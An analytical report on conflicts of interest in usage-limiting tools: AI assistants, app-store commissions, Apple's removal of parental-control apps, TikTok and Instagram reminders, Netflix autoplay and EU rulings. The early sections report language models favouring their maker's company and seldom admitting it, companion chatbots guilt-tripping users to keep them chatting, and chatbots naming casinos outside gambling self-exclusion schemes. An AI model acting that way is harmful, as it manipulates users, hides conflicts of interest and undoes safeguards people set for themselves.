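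Disclosure helped only a little. In the question about the bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first, and because a model with a lower score may simply care less about its maker. They also note that the biases are often small.

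An assistant's name alone may influence which company it favours. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company that matched the identity they had just been given, so a model switched its preference when told that it belonged to a rival. Assistants are usually told who they are in their system prompt.

None of these studies asked an assistant to help someone use its owner's product less. They measured favouritism in what assistants said about a company's reputation and prospects, whereas a request to limit use threatens the company's revenue. Finke and Casper also tested the models through a developer service. The Gemini app adds Google's own instructions and links to YouTube, so finding no favouritism in the underlying model doesn't rule it out in the app.

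### Advertisements that users miss

If an assistant did favour its owner, many users would probably not notice. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and could include advertisements in its answers. The system identified the topic of a conversation, compiled a profile of the user from their messages, picked one of ten products related to the topic, and worked it into the reply. According to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), a participant who asked for a diet and exercise plan might be recommended a particular calorie-counting app.

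In one study, 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. They didn't know that the study was about advertising. Of those given labelled advertisements, 49% noticed no advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. Once they learned of the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

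Very few people clicked on the label. Several understandably asked the chatbot itself about the advertising, but that meant relying on the system they were asking about. A label can also be attached only to a product that appears in an answer, so it can't show that an assistant has left out the strictest app blocker.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, first in the United States and by August also in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules. Advertisements appear only to adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. They are labelled, are separate from the answer and do not influence it. OpenAI keeps them away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, and doesn't show advertisers anyone's conversations.

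These rules would forbid the hidden product placement that Tang and colleagues simulated, but they don't remove the conflict of interest when a user asks for help cutting back. OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation. In its own example, a person looking up recipes sees advertisements for meal kits or grocery delivery. Someone who asks how to spend less on takeaway food could get excellent, independent advice and still see a delivery service advertised underneath, so the page as a whole would work against the request.

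The promise about answers also doesn't cover how much people use the assistant. Advertisers can pay per thousand views or per click, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes, so longer and more frequent conversations give OpenAI more advertising to sell. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. This suits a person who wants to chat less, since it limits their use and removes the advertising.

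OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because the participants in Tang's study also trusted a chatbot whose answers were not independent.

Outside researchers have begun to check who sees advertising on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in October, examines this for the free and low-cost tiers. In August, the same three researchers and Ro Encarnación had released an audit that used 91 simulated accounts. It found that lower-income users were more likely to be exposed to advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI's word about whether advertisements change the answers, which that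 finding does not address.

### Helping people to use the assistant less

The conflict is most direct when a user wants to limit their use of the assistant itself. The clearest evidence of steering comes from companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. In about two out of five cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

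In experiments, such replies increased people's activity in the app after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to give up the app, so an owner that measured only session length would wrongly count the replies as a success.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. It said it cared less about how much time people spent than about whether they had done what they came for, and that it also paid attention to whether they came back. A break reminder that users can dismiss is a weak commitment device, and it is compatible with a goal of frequent return visits. Six months later, OpenAI began to sell advertising, which gave it a stronger reason to care about time spent.

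Whether people would be better off using an assistant less is a separate question. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 assistants and checked whether participants had sent messages to ChatGPT from another device.

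Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, which is a small effect. The 14-day group also reported more contact with people in person, and some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Working hours, emotional state and broader well-being didn't change noticeably.

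Two weeks after the block ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members also reported using AI less than the others. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups, so it is unclear whether the break led to a lasting change in habits.

The experiment has some weaknesses. In the main study, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, and people who drop out may differ from those who stay. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had broken the rules at least once, which would tend to make the measured effect too small. All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample may be missing people who depend on it heavily.

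The results also concern complete abstinence, enforced by researchers who had nothing to lose from it, and a daily cap might do less. People who spent more time with AI each day didn't benefit more from stopping, although those who had held an account for longer did. This gives little support to the idea that cutting an hour of use brings a proportionate gain. But it does suggest that an owner can't assume practical use is harmless just because nobody treats the assistant as a friend.

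### Chatbots that named unlicensed casinos

Some of the worst answers to people with a gambling problem probably have nothing to do with an owner's revenue. In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (2026), Peigné and Portocarrero of the outlet Investigate Europe describe tests of seven chatbots in ten European countries. Three quarters of the replies recommended gambling sites without a European licence.

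Some of the questions were written from the point of view of someone trying to get round their own self-exclusion. All seven chatbots named casinos outside GAMSTOP, the British scheme that lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling sites, and several praised such casinos for their looser rules. For a person who had excluded themselves in a calmer moment, the assistant was helping to undo a safeguard that was working.

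Peigné and Portocarrero report no payments from the casinos to the chatbots' owners, although the article describes the chatbots as "advertising" the casinos. The seven owners also earn their money in different ways, so something they have in common would explain the shared failure more easily than greed. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data, because illegal operators fill the web with promotional pages and the models learn to talk about gambling from them.

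The chatbots were also doing what the user had asked. A model trained to be helpful will tend to provide a list when asked for one, unless its owner has trained it to treat that list as dangerous. Such training seems possible, because Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives, but the reporters had recorded it listing casinos outside GAMSTOP with a warning.

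An owner may still have been slow to fix the problem because doing so brings in no money. But refusing these requests would cost the owner of a general-purpose assistant very little, whereas helping people watch less YouTube could cost Google a lot. Better safeguards could therefore solve the casino problem without changing how the owners earn money.

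## What happened when phone makers and app stores ran the limits?

Apple and Google have offered tools for limiting phone use since 2018. Both also run the stores through which people pay for games and subscriptions on their phones, and decide what competing apps may do. That makes them the closest precedent for an assistant whose owner profits from what users ask it to limit.

### A few players pay most of the commission

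When someone buys extra lives in an iPhone game, Apple collects the money, keeps a commission, traditionally 30%, and passes the rest to the developer. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, took Apple to court over this arrangement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) that games brought in about 70% of App Store revenue. Fewer than 10% of the store's customers provided that revenue, and more than 80% of accounts brought in almost nothing.

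Spending within games was even more concentrated. The spending figures below are for 2017 and come from the ruling. The last two columns are calculations that assume a 30% commission.

| Players on iPhones and iPads | Share of game spending | Average spent in a year | Apple's commission per player | Game commission lost if the group halved its spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 64% | $2,694 | $808 | 32% |
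| Next 3% | 20% | $373 | $112 | 10% |
| Next 2% | 4% | $104 | $31 | 2% |
| Other 94% | 12% | – | – | 6% |

The ruling also describes the top 6% as each spending more than $750 a year, but that threshold doesn't fit the averages for two of the three groups. The shares are probably more reliable.

Helping the lowest-spending 94 of every 100 players to halve their spending would therefore cost Apple about 6% of its game commission. Helping just the heaviest spender of the 100 to do the same would cost it five times as much. In planning its games business, Apple noted that it had to think mainly about how its services would affect the "engagement and spend of this 6%", meaning the other six players in every 100. The court quoted this as evidence about the store's strategy and didn't connect it with any limiting tool.

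The judge said that the heaviest spenders seemed to be buying on impulse and that both Apple and Epic made significant profits from them. The issue was outside the scope of an antitrust case, but she called it "an area worthy of attention". She also accepted an expert's estimate that the App Store's operating margin was above 75% in 2018 and 2019, so most of any lost commission would have been lost profit.

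Games have since become a smaller share of the business. According to Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026), people spent $167 billion on in-app purchases in 2025, and other apps overtook games for the first time. 80 Level's *App Store Gaming Revenue in 2025 Outpaces Google Play and Steam Combined* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that games brought in $52.5 billion on the App Store and $30 billion on Google Play, together about half of the total. These totals don't show how much still comes from a few heavy spenders.

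Generative AI apps led the growth. People spent 108% more on them in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and ChatGPT accounted for roughly 60% of that spending, according to Sensor Tower figures published by 9to5Mac. When a subscriber pays for ChatGPT through the App Store, Apple gains a financial interest in how attached that person is to another company's assistant.

### What a time limit stops

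Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing both count the minutes a person spends in each app and interrupt use when a daily allowance runs out. They differ in how the user gets back into the app.

When an app's time limit runs out on an iPhone running iOS 26 or earlier, a notice covers the app. The user can tap "Ignore Limit" and continue for another 15 minutes or the rest of the day. Android closes the app and greys out its icon until midnight. To reopen it sooner, the user has to raise or delete the timer in the settings, which takes longer than a tap but doesn't require waiting or anyone else's permission.

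Apple's Screen Time is a stronger commitment device when someone else holds the passcode that protects its settings. Apple designed the passcode for parents and can alert them when somebody enters it on a child's device. An adult can ask a friend to choose the code, since anyone who chooses their own can always undo the limit.

Both tools limit time, but app stores earn their commission on spending. A player can spend $100 in two minutes and stay well within a one-hour limit. A time limit may therefore do little for a person whose problem is spending, and it threatens Apple's revenue less than an equally strict spending limit would. Google has more to lose from time limits because it also earns money from advertising.

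The built-in tools probably save less than the 22 minutes a day recorded in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, because its participants had more help with the settings and often faced a wait or a firm block. Apple and Google could measure the effect of their own tools by prompting a random selection of adults to set limits, then publish the change in minutes of use.

### Apple removes its rivals' apps

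Parents could buy apps to limit a child's iPhone use long before Apple made its own. Because Apple keeps iPhone apps separate from one another, several developers relied on mobile device management (MDM), which employers use to control their staff's phones. MDM let parents see which apps a child used and block them remotely.

Apple released Screen Time with iOS 12 in September 2018. *Apple's Crackdown on Parental Control Apps* (Reisinger, 2019) summarizes *The New York Times*'s findings on the months that followed. In January 2019, Apple wrote to Mobicip, which had been in the store for years, demanding that it remove certain features. Mobicip asked which ones and, by its own account, got no answer before Apple removed the app. In February, Apple removed another app, OurPact, without warning. By late April, it had removed 11 of the 17 most popular parental-control apps.

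The developers accused Apple of removing competition for Screen Time. "Suddenly we don't have a business anymore," Mobicip's chief executive told the newspaper. Two other companies, Qustodio and Kidslox, complained to the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law.

Apple responded to the newspaper's report within a day. In *The facts about parental control apps* (2019), it argued that MDM gave outside firms access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history, and that hackers could exploit it. Apple said it had given developers 30 days to update their apps and had removed only those that failed to comply. It named two competing apps that remained in the store and insisted that the dispute was about security, not competition.

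Apple soon eased its restrictions. In June 2019 it let parental-control apps use MDM again, provided they didn't sell or share the data. In 2021 it opened an interface that let other developers' apps limit a child's apps without controlling the whole phone, and a year later it extended this to adults who wanted to limit themselves.

### The Russian ruling

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had sold its Safe Kids app through the App Store for three years before Apple told it to stop using configuration profiles, the files that let mobile device management (MDM) control a phone. MacRumors' *Russia's Anti-Monopoly Watchdog Says Apple Abused Dominant App Store Position* (2020) reports that Kaspersky's complaint led the Russian competition authority to open an investigation in August 2019.

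A year later the authority found that Apple had abused its dominant position. According to FAS Russia's *Ruling and remedies on the case No.110110-242019 against Apple Inc* (2020), Apple began restricting rival apps in autumn 2018, after it released Screen Time, and the apps lost important functions. Screen Time used iPhone software capabilities that Apple did not offer to other developers.

The authority ordered Apple to let developers distribute parental-control apps without losing those functions, and to stop giving its own apps priority. Apple also had to delete rules that allowed it to reject apps even if they met every requirement.

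Apple challenged the decision in court. It argued that Russian law exempts companies exercising their intellectual property rights, and that the App Store is Apple's own software, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Inc. vs Russian antitrust authorities*. The authority replied that the exemption didn't apply because developers receive a service from Apple and don't copy or alter the App Store. In April 2021 the authority fined Apple 906 million rubles ($12.1 million), The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Apple rejected the accusations.

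The ruling calls for some caution, since a Russian authority sided with a Russian company against an American one. But its main factual findings don't depend on the authority's sympathies, because the order of events is public and Apple doesn't deny that it barred the apps from using MDM.

### Privacy or business?

Apple had a real privacy argument. MDM gives an outside company deep access to a phone, and several of the developers admitted using it. Apple says it began looking into the practice in early 2017 and changed its guidelines in the middle of that year, more than a year before Screen Time appeared. If so, it didn't invent the objection to suit its new product.

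But concern for privacy doesn't explain the timing well. Apple left the apps up for over a year after changing its guidelines, and acted against them once it had its own tool. If Mobicip's account is right, Apple also failed to tell a developer how to fix the problem, which is hard to explain if Apple only wanted the problem fixed. In June 2019 Apple allowed MDM again, with conditions on the use of data, which suggests that it could have protected children's privacy without removing the apps.

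The argument is an even weaker explanation for why Apple kept safer tools for itself. In a statement published by Global Security Mag, Kaspersky complained that Apple kept using the capabilities it had begun creating for Screen Time without restriction, but refused them to other developers. Apple could reply that a public interface takes longer to build safely than a private one. That may justify some delay, but Apple could have let the old apps continue under supervision until the new interface was ready.

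A good test of Apple's motive would have compared its treatment of parental-control apps with its treatment of consumer apps that used MDM but didn't compete with any Apple product. If Apple had removed both kinds at the same time and with the same notice, privacy would be the better explanation. FAS Russia's published summary includes neither this comparison nor a finding about motive.

Apple may have wanted families to use its own tool, which gives them a reason to keep buying iPhones. The evidence bears mainly on this motive. None of the findings supports a second possible motive, that Apple wanted weaker limits so that children would spend more in games. Apple also gave up any commission it was earning on subscriptions to the rival apps.

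Whatever Apple intended, many parents lost a tool from a company with no stake in games and had to rely on one from Apple, which earned a commission on games. The owner of an AI assistant could cause the same change by refusing outside apps the access they need to set limits. Privacy would again be a plausible reason, because an app that enforces limits needs to know a lot about what its user does.

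### Commissions on casino-style games

Several lawsuits over social casino games, which imitate slot machines, centre on heavy spenders. Players start with free virtual chips and, when they run out, can wait for more or buy some immediately. They can win only more chips, which they cannot exchange for cash. Even so, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that one such game, Big Fish Casino, was illegal gambling under Washington State law.

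Since 2021, players of casino-style games have been suing Apple, Google and Meta, which offer the games through the App Store, Google Play and Facebook. Outside developers make the games, but the players object that the three companies process every purchase of chips and keep 30%. The players estimate that this has brought the companies more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Apple, Google, Meta must face lawsuits over casino-style gambling apps*.

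In Edelson PC's *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response Brief* (2026), the players' lawyers allege that people lose about $6 billion a year in social casinos. They say one app took in about $400 million, of which the companies kept $120 million. They also accuse the games' developers of singling out the highest spenders, whom the industry calls "whales". One plaintiff, Ben Kramer, says he lost about $220,000. If he bought all his chips through the three companies, their share would have been about $66,000.

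No court has tested these figures yet. The parties are still arguing about whether Section 230, part of a 1996 law, blocks the lawsuits. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. On September 30, 2025, Judge Edward Davila ruled that it didn't protect the companies here, because processing a payment is not publishing. He dismissed some claims on other grounds but let consumer-protection claims against Apple proceed under the laws of seven states.

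The companies reply that payment can't be separated from content. In its appeal brief, Apple (2026) points out that publishers have always collected money for a work, kept a share and passed the rest to the author. Apple could lawfully process a newspaper subscription in the same way, so the game's content would be what makes the payment unlawful. In a brief filed the same day, Meta (2026) warns that the judge's reasoning would also expose services that sell other people's audiobooks, newsletters and podcasts.

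Section 230 shields the companies from any duty to monitor content, so much depends on whether they would have to do so to obey the law. Davila accepted that a company can only tell whether a payment is lawful by checking which app it came from. He reasoned that the companies could avoid checking if they stopped processing in-app payments, although this would cause "dramatic upheaval". Apple answers that Congress meant to prevent just this kind of duty, which makes a company choose between monitoring and leaving the business. The players' lawyers propose a less drastic option, which is to examine payment requests as they arrive. These requests are private messages, so checking them would not mean monitoring published content.

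Identifying the payments under the lawyers' proposal seems workable, because a store must know which app a purchase came from to pay the developer. Deciding which games count as gambling in which states would be much harder, and that difficulty is the stronger part of the companies' case.

The federal appeals court for the western states agreed in December 2025 to hear the companies' appeals, and Davila paused the lawsuits in the meantime. The companies filed their opening briefs in April 2026, and the players responded in July. The most recent filing listed in *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's record of the case, is the centre's own July 17 brief supporting the players. The record lists no decision on the new appeals.

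A win for the players at this stage would only let their claims proceed, but it would still change the stores' incentives somewhat. Today a store earns more from a player who can't stop, and the player bears the loss. If the store might have to repay some of that money, it would have a financial reason to look for such players in its purchase records and offer them a limit.

### New controls, mostly for parents

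In June 2026, Apple announced a redesign of Screen Time for iOS 27, the iPhone software due that autumn (Apple, 2026). Parents can set a daily time allowance for a category such as games or social media, and Apple suggests an amount based on the child's age. Parents can also set schedules for different times of day, block access during a meal with one tap, and grant extra time when a child needs to finish something.

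The redesign closes some loopholes. A limit on a category is harder to get around than a limit on one app, since a child can't just switch to another game. 9to5Mac's *Apple is giving Screen Time and parental controls a long overdue upgrade* (2026) reports that if a parent has blocked YouTube, its videos won't play inside other websites either. But every device in the family group must run the new software, so one old tablet could keep a household from using the redesigned version.

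Apple presents all of these features as parental controls. Its announcement includes no estimate of how much they reduce children's use, no suggested allowance for adults who want to play less, and no monthly cap on spending in games, although parents can already require a child to ask before each purchase. A spending cap would protect heavy spenders more than a time cap would, and it would cost Apple more.

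Google has been working on a feature for adults, but so far it mostly provides information rather than limits. The weekly summary that Siddiqui tried in November 2026 shows the user's average time in each type of app and which app they opened most. A button on its last screen opens Gemini with a prewritten question about the settings.

Gemini did not have access to the usage figures in that test. Even if Google gives it access, the user would still have to set any app timer by hand. When Siddiqui tested the summary, Google had not released it or said whether it would.

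## Do the time limits in streaming and video apps reduce viewing?

TikTok tested a time limit on its teenage users, and the result became public by accident. When Kentucky and other states sued the company in October 2024, Kentucky blacked out the passages of its complaint that drew on TikTok's internal documents. Reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it elsewhere. A state judge then sealed the complaint, but *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) and ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describe its contents.

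### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors, saying it wanted to help them manage their time. Teenagers who reach the limit see a prompt, which is easy to bypass or disable.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok judged the limit by three measures, the first being greater public trust in TikTok through press coverage, and that none of the three was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. In TikTok's experiment, average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still 47 minutes above the limit.

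TikTok had also planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, according to the complaint. The limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut adults' use by 16%, so a tool that worked equally well for teenagers would have triggered this review. Kentucky says an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected TikTok's "core metrics". "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," said a project manager quoted by Allyn and colleagues.

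TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He said TikTok had introduced its default time limits voluntarily and criticized the news organizations for publishing sealed material. His statement did not address the test figures.

Those figures are more certain than TikTok's motives, because they come from its own measurements. A company might reasonably review any change that moved a major metric by 10%, and "revisit" doesn't have to mean "weaken". But Kentucky says that TikTok didn't try to strengthen the limit after learning how little effect it had. An owner that wanted the limit to work would have worried more about a 1.4% fall than about a 10% one.

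The limit could still have helped some people, even though the average reduction was small. Most of these teenagers had not asked for a limit. If one in ten wanted to cut down and watched 15 minutes less, while the others ignored the prompt, the average would also fall by 1.5 minutes. TikTok could have checked this by asking teenagers in advance whether they wanted to watch less, then comparing those who did with those who didn't.

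TikTok also shows videos that encourage people to take a break from scrolling. An executive internally called them a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

### Netflix without autoplay

Netflix earns nothing directly from an extra episode on an ad-free plan, but frequent viewers have more reason to keep paying. By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it.

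Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, measured the effect of this default. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Half, chosen at random, switched it off for 10 to 17 days, and a browser extension checked that they left it off. All participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix so the researchers could compare the study period with the previous six months.

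Relative to each group's earlier habits, people without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group. Their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't clearly change, which suggests they came back about as often but stopped sooner.

Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, probably because taking part made people think about Netflix, but it rose less in the group without autoplay. Participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day before the study. The control group's viewing must therefore have risen to more than about 71 minutes, so switching off autoplay cut viewing by less than 30%.

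The size of the effect is uncertain. The sample was small, and the researchers estimated normal variation from 164 overlapping stretches of the earlier six months, which contain only about 16 separate periods. The records also count video that plays while someone sleeps, and several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may be video that nobody watched.

Before the experiment, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. But 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, and they all had autoplay on. Having to act between episodes made some people more aware of their viewing. One participant realized they were on their third episode when they reached for the remote a third time.

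Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. If only that third left it off and each watched 21 minutes less a day, average viewing across the whole group would fall by about seven minutes a day.

### Switches, reminders and advertising plans

At the time of the experiment, people could turn off Netflix's autoplay only in the account settings on its website, although turning it off there applied to every device. 92% of participants watched on a smart TV. In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, Schaffner argues that a five-second countdown gives viewers hardly any time to reconsider why they opened the app.

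Netflix has a separate switch for automatic previews, according to Android Authority. This switch may matter too, because in 60% of cases where participants started a new title, they had already seen a trailer or clip for it. But on televisions, the switch doesn't stop previews on a title's own page, according to Gadget Hacks. Netflix also pauses after a long period without input to ask whether anyone is still watching, which helps viewers who have fallen asleep more than those who want another episode.

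YouTube's autoplay works in much the same way, and users can switch it off. YouTube also offers reminders to take a break or go to bed, but users can dismiss them. Its zero-minute setting for Shorts is stronger because it hides the feed instead of interrupting it.

Advertising has made Netflix's incentives more like YouTube's. Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with advertisements in late 2022, and an extra hour of viewing on that plan gives it more advertising to sell. A cut of 21 minutes a day is about ten and a half hours a month. If each hour brought in a hypothetical 10 cents in advertising revenue, Netflix would lose about a dollar a month for each subscriber on that plan who turned autoplay off. On the plan without advertising, it would lose nothing unless the subscriber cancelled.

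YouTube Premium removes advertisements for a fee, which weakens the incentive in the same way for subscribers. But a company that designs one app for both subscribers and viewers who see advertisements may choose its defaults to suit the advertising business.

### Instagram's break reminder

Meta launched Take a Break on Instagram in December 2021. The tool suggests a pause after someone has scrolled for a set time, and teenagers originally had to switch it on themselves. Meta reported in *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but it did not report how many had set them.

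Evidence emerged in August 2026, when California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, accusing it of misleading the public about its apps' dangers to young people. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used Meta's reminder to take a break, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that fewer than 0.165% had switched it on and then taken the break, as The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports. The figures may come from different dates, but together they suggest that out of 1,000 teenagers, about 18 used the reminder and fewer than two paused when it appeared.

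Volichenko also testified that Instagram had considered turning the tool on by default and had refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics. He said leaders also declined to turn on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, by default for younger teenagers. Quiet Mode reached 8.7% of teenagers, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. When he raised the low figures for Take a Break, he was told not to worry, because his team existed partly to protect the company against coming lawsuits.

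If Volichenko's account is right, Instagram's leaders didn't just neglect the tool. They knowingly chose the setting that protected engagement.

Meta's lawyer pointed out that even a tiny percentage of Instagram's teenagers amounts to hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. When asked whether Meta's communication had been a sham, he said it was accurate but the company's goal had not been ambitious enough. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained the low figures differently, saying, "Most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

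That may be partly true, but low take-up is weak evidence of low demand, since most adults in the *Digital Addiction* study set limits once researchers showed them how. Meta could have run a similar test with teenagers before concluding that they weren't interested.

Meta turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after its launch and a year after the states sued. Users under 16 need a parent's consent to turn it off. In 2025, Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. Like the earlier 90%, this figure measures whether users kept the settings, not how long they spent in the app, and users can dismiss a reminder every time it appears without turning it off.

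A June 2026 report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers also criticized how easily young people could dismiss the time reminders. Meta replied that the reminders worked as intended because they let young people decide for themselves, while parents could set strict limits, according to CNN's *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (2026). Meta's position is coherent, but it means a teenager who wants a firm limit has to ask a parent for one.

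### A settlement, and less evidence about YouTube

Meta ended the Oakland trial on August 26, 2026, by agreeing to pay $17 billion and change its apps, so the court never ruled on this testimony. The proposed agreement includes a "hard cap" on children's daily time and a ban on push notifications during weekday school hours, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). Meta continued to deny wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed the judge's approval on August 28 (Fortune, 2026).

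A hard cap would be much stronger than a reminder, but a determined teenager could open a second account. The agreement requires Meta to look for such accounts, although Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) includes a warning that teenagers could still get around the rules. Another weakness is that some of the main features for maximizing engagement stay on by default, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*.

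According to Tech Policy Press (2026), the agreement also has a second phase that would extend the limits on children's use to other companies that join. Meta would pay more if those companies contributed too. It might still benefit, because it would lose less from a cap if teenagers who reached the limit couldn't simply move to TikTok or YouTube.

The lawsuits have revealed much less about YouTube's limiting tools. In a November 2025 court filing, plaintiffs alleged that Meta deliberately designed its youth safety features to be ineffective and rarely used, but their allegations against the other platforms were less detailed, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta settled the first federal case brought by a school district in May 2026, and the next is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

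In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Google and Meta negligent and ordered them to pay $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. The verdict concerned the platforms' overall design and doesn't show whether YouTube's reminders or timers reduce viewing.

### The European case on addictive design

European regulators have gone further and asked for changes to the feed itself. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms in the European Union to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok had broken it through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and personalized recommendations.

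According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's time-management tools didn't seem effective because they were "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction", and its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations.

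TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It argued that it already offered sleep reminders and other wellbeing features (Digital Watch, *TikTok accused of breaching EU digital safety rules*).

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta. By then Instagram had turned its reminders on by default for teenagers, but the Commission found that the reminders were still easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. Meta replied that the Commission had not properly considered its teen accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap use at 15 minutes a day.

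The Commission's view of easily dismissed tools fits TikTok's test result. But the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) gives no figure for the minutes Meta's tools saved, so outsiders can't judge how large a reduction the Commission considers meaningful. The finding's legal basis is also open to challenge, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026).

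Neither case on addictive design has produced a reported fine or final decision. On November 6, 2026, the Commission added a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed can draw vulnerable people into repeated videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and still had to respond formally in mid-November, according to *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026).

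The largest possible fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) estimates TikTok's turnover at just over €30 billion, so its maximum fine would be about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker instead applies the percentage to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. The maximum would then be about $11 billion, which would give the company a far stronger reason to accept less viewing.

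Dittmer argues that enforcement is slow because regulators have to prove that a design breaks the law without clear standards to measure it against. She wants the EU's planned laws on children's safety and digital fairness to set binding standards and make companies prove that they meet them.

### Why some tools changed viewing and others didn't

The tools with the best evidence differ in how they start and in what a user must do to continue.

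| Tool | How it starts | What continuing requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute limit | On by default for minors | Bypassing a prompt | 1.5 minutes a day less, or 1.4% |
| Instagram's Take a Break before the 2024 change | Teenager switches it on | Dismissing a reminder | At one point, 1.8% of teenagers used it |
| Netflix with autoplay off | Participant switches autoplay off for a study | Choosing to play each episode | 21 minutes a day less than the control group |
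| App limits in *Digital Addiction* | Participant sets them with guidance | Extending the limit, in some cases after a wait, or not possible | 22 minutes a day less, or 16% |

The comparison is only rough, because the results come from different groups of people and the adults in the last two rows had volunteered for research. Still, TikTok's test shows that turning a tool on by default adds little if the tool is weak. The default does reach people who never open the settings, which Take a Break had trouble doing.

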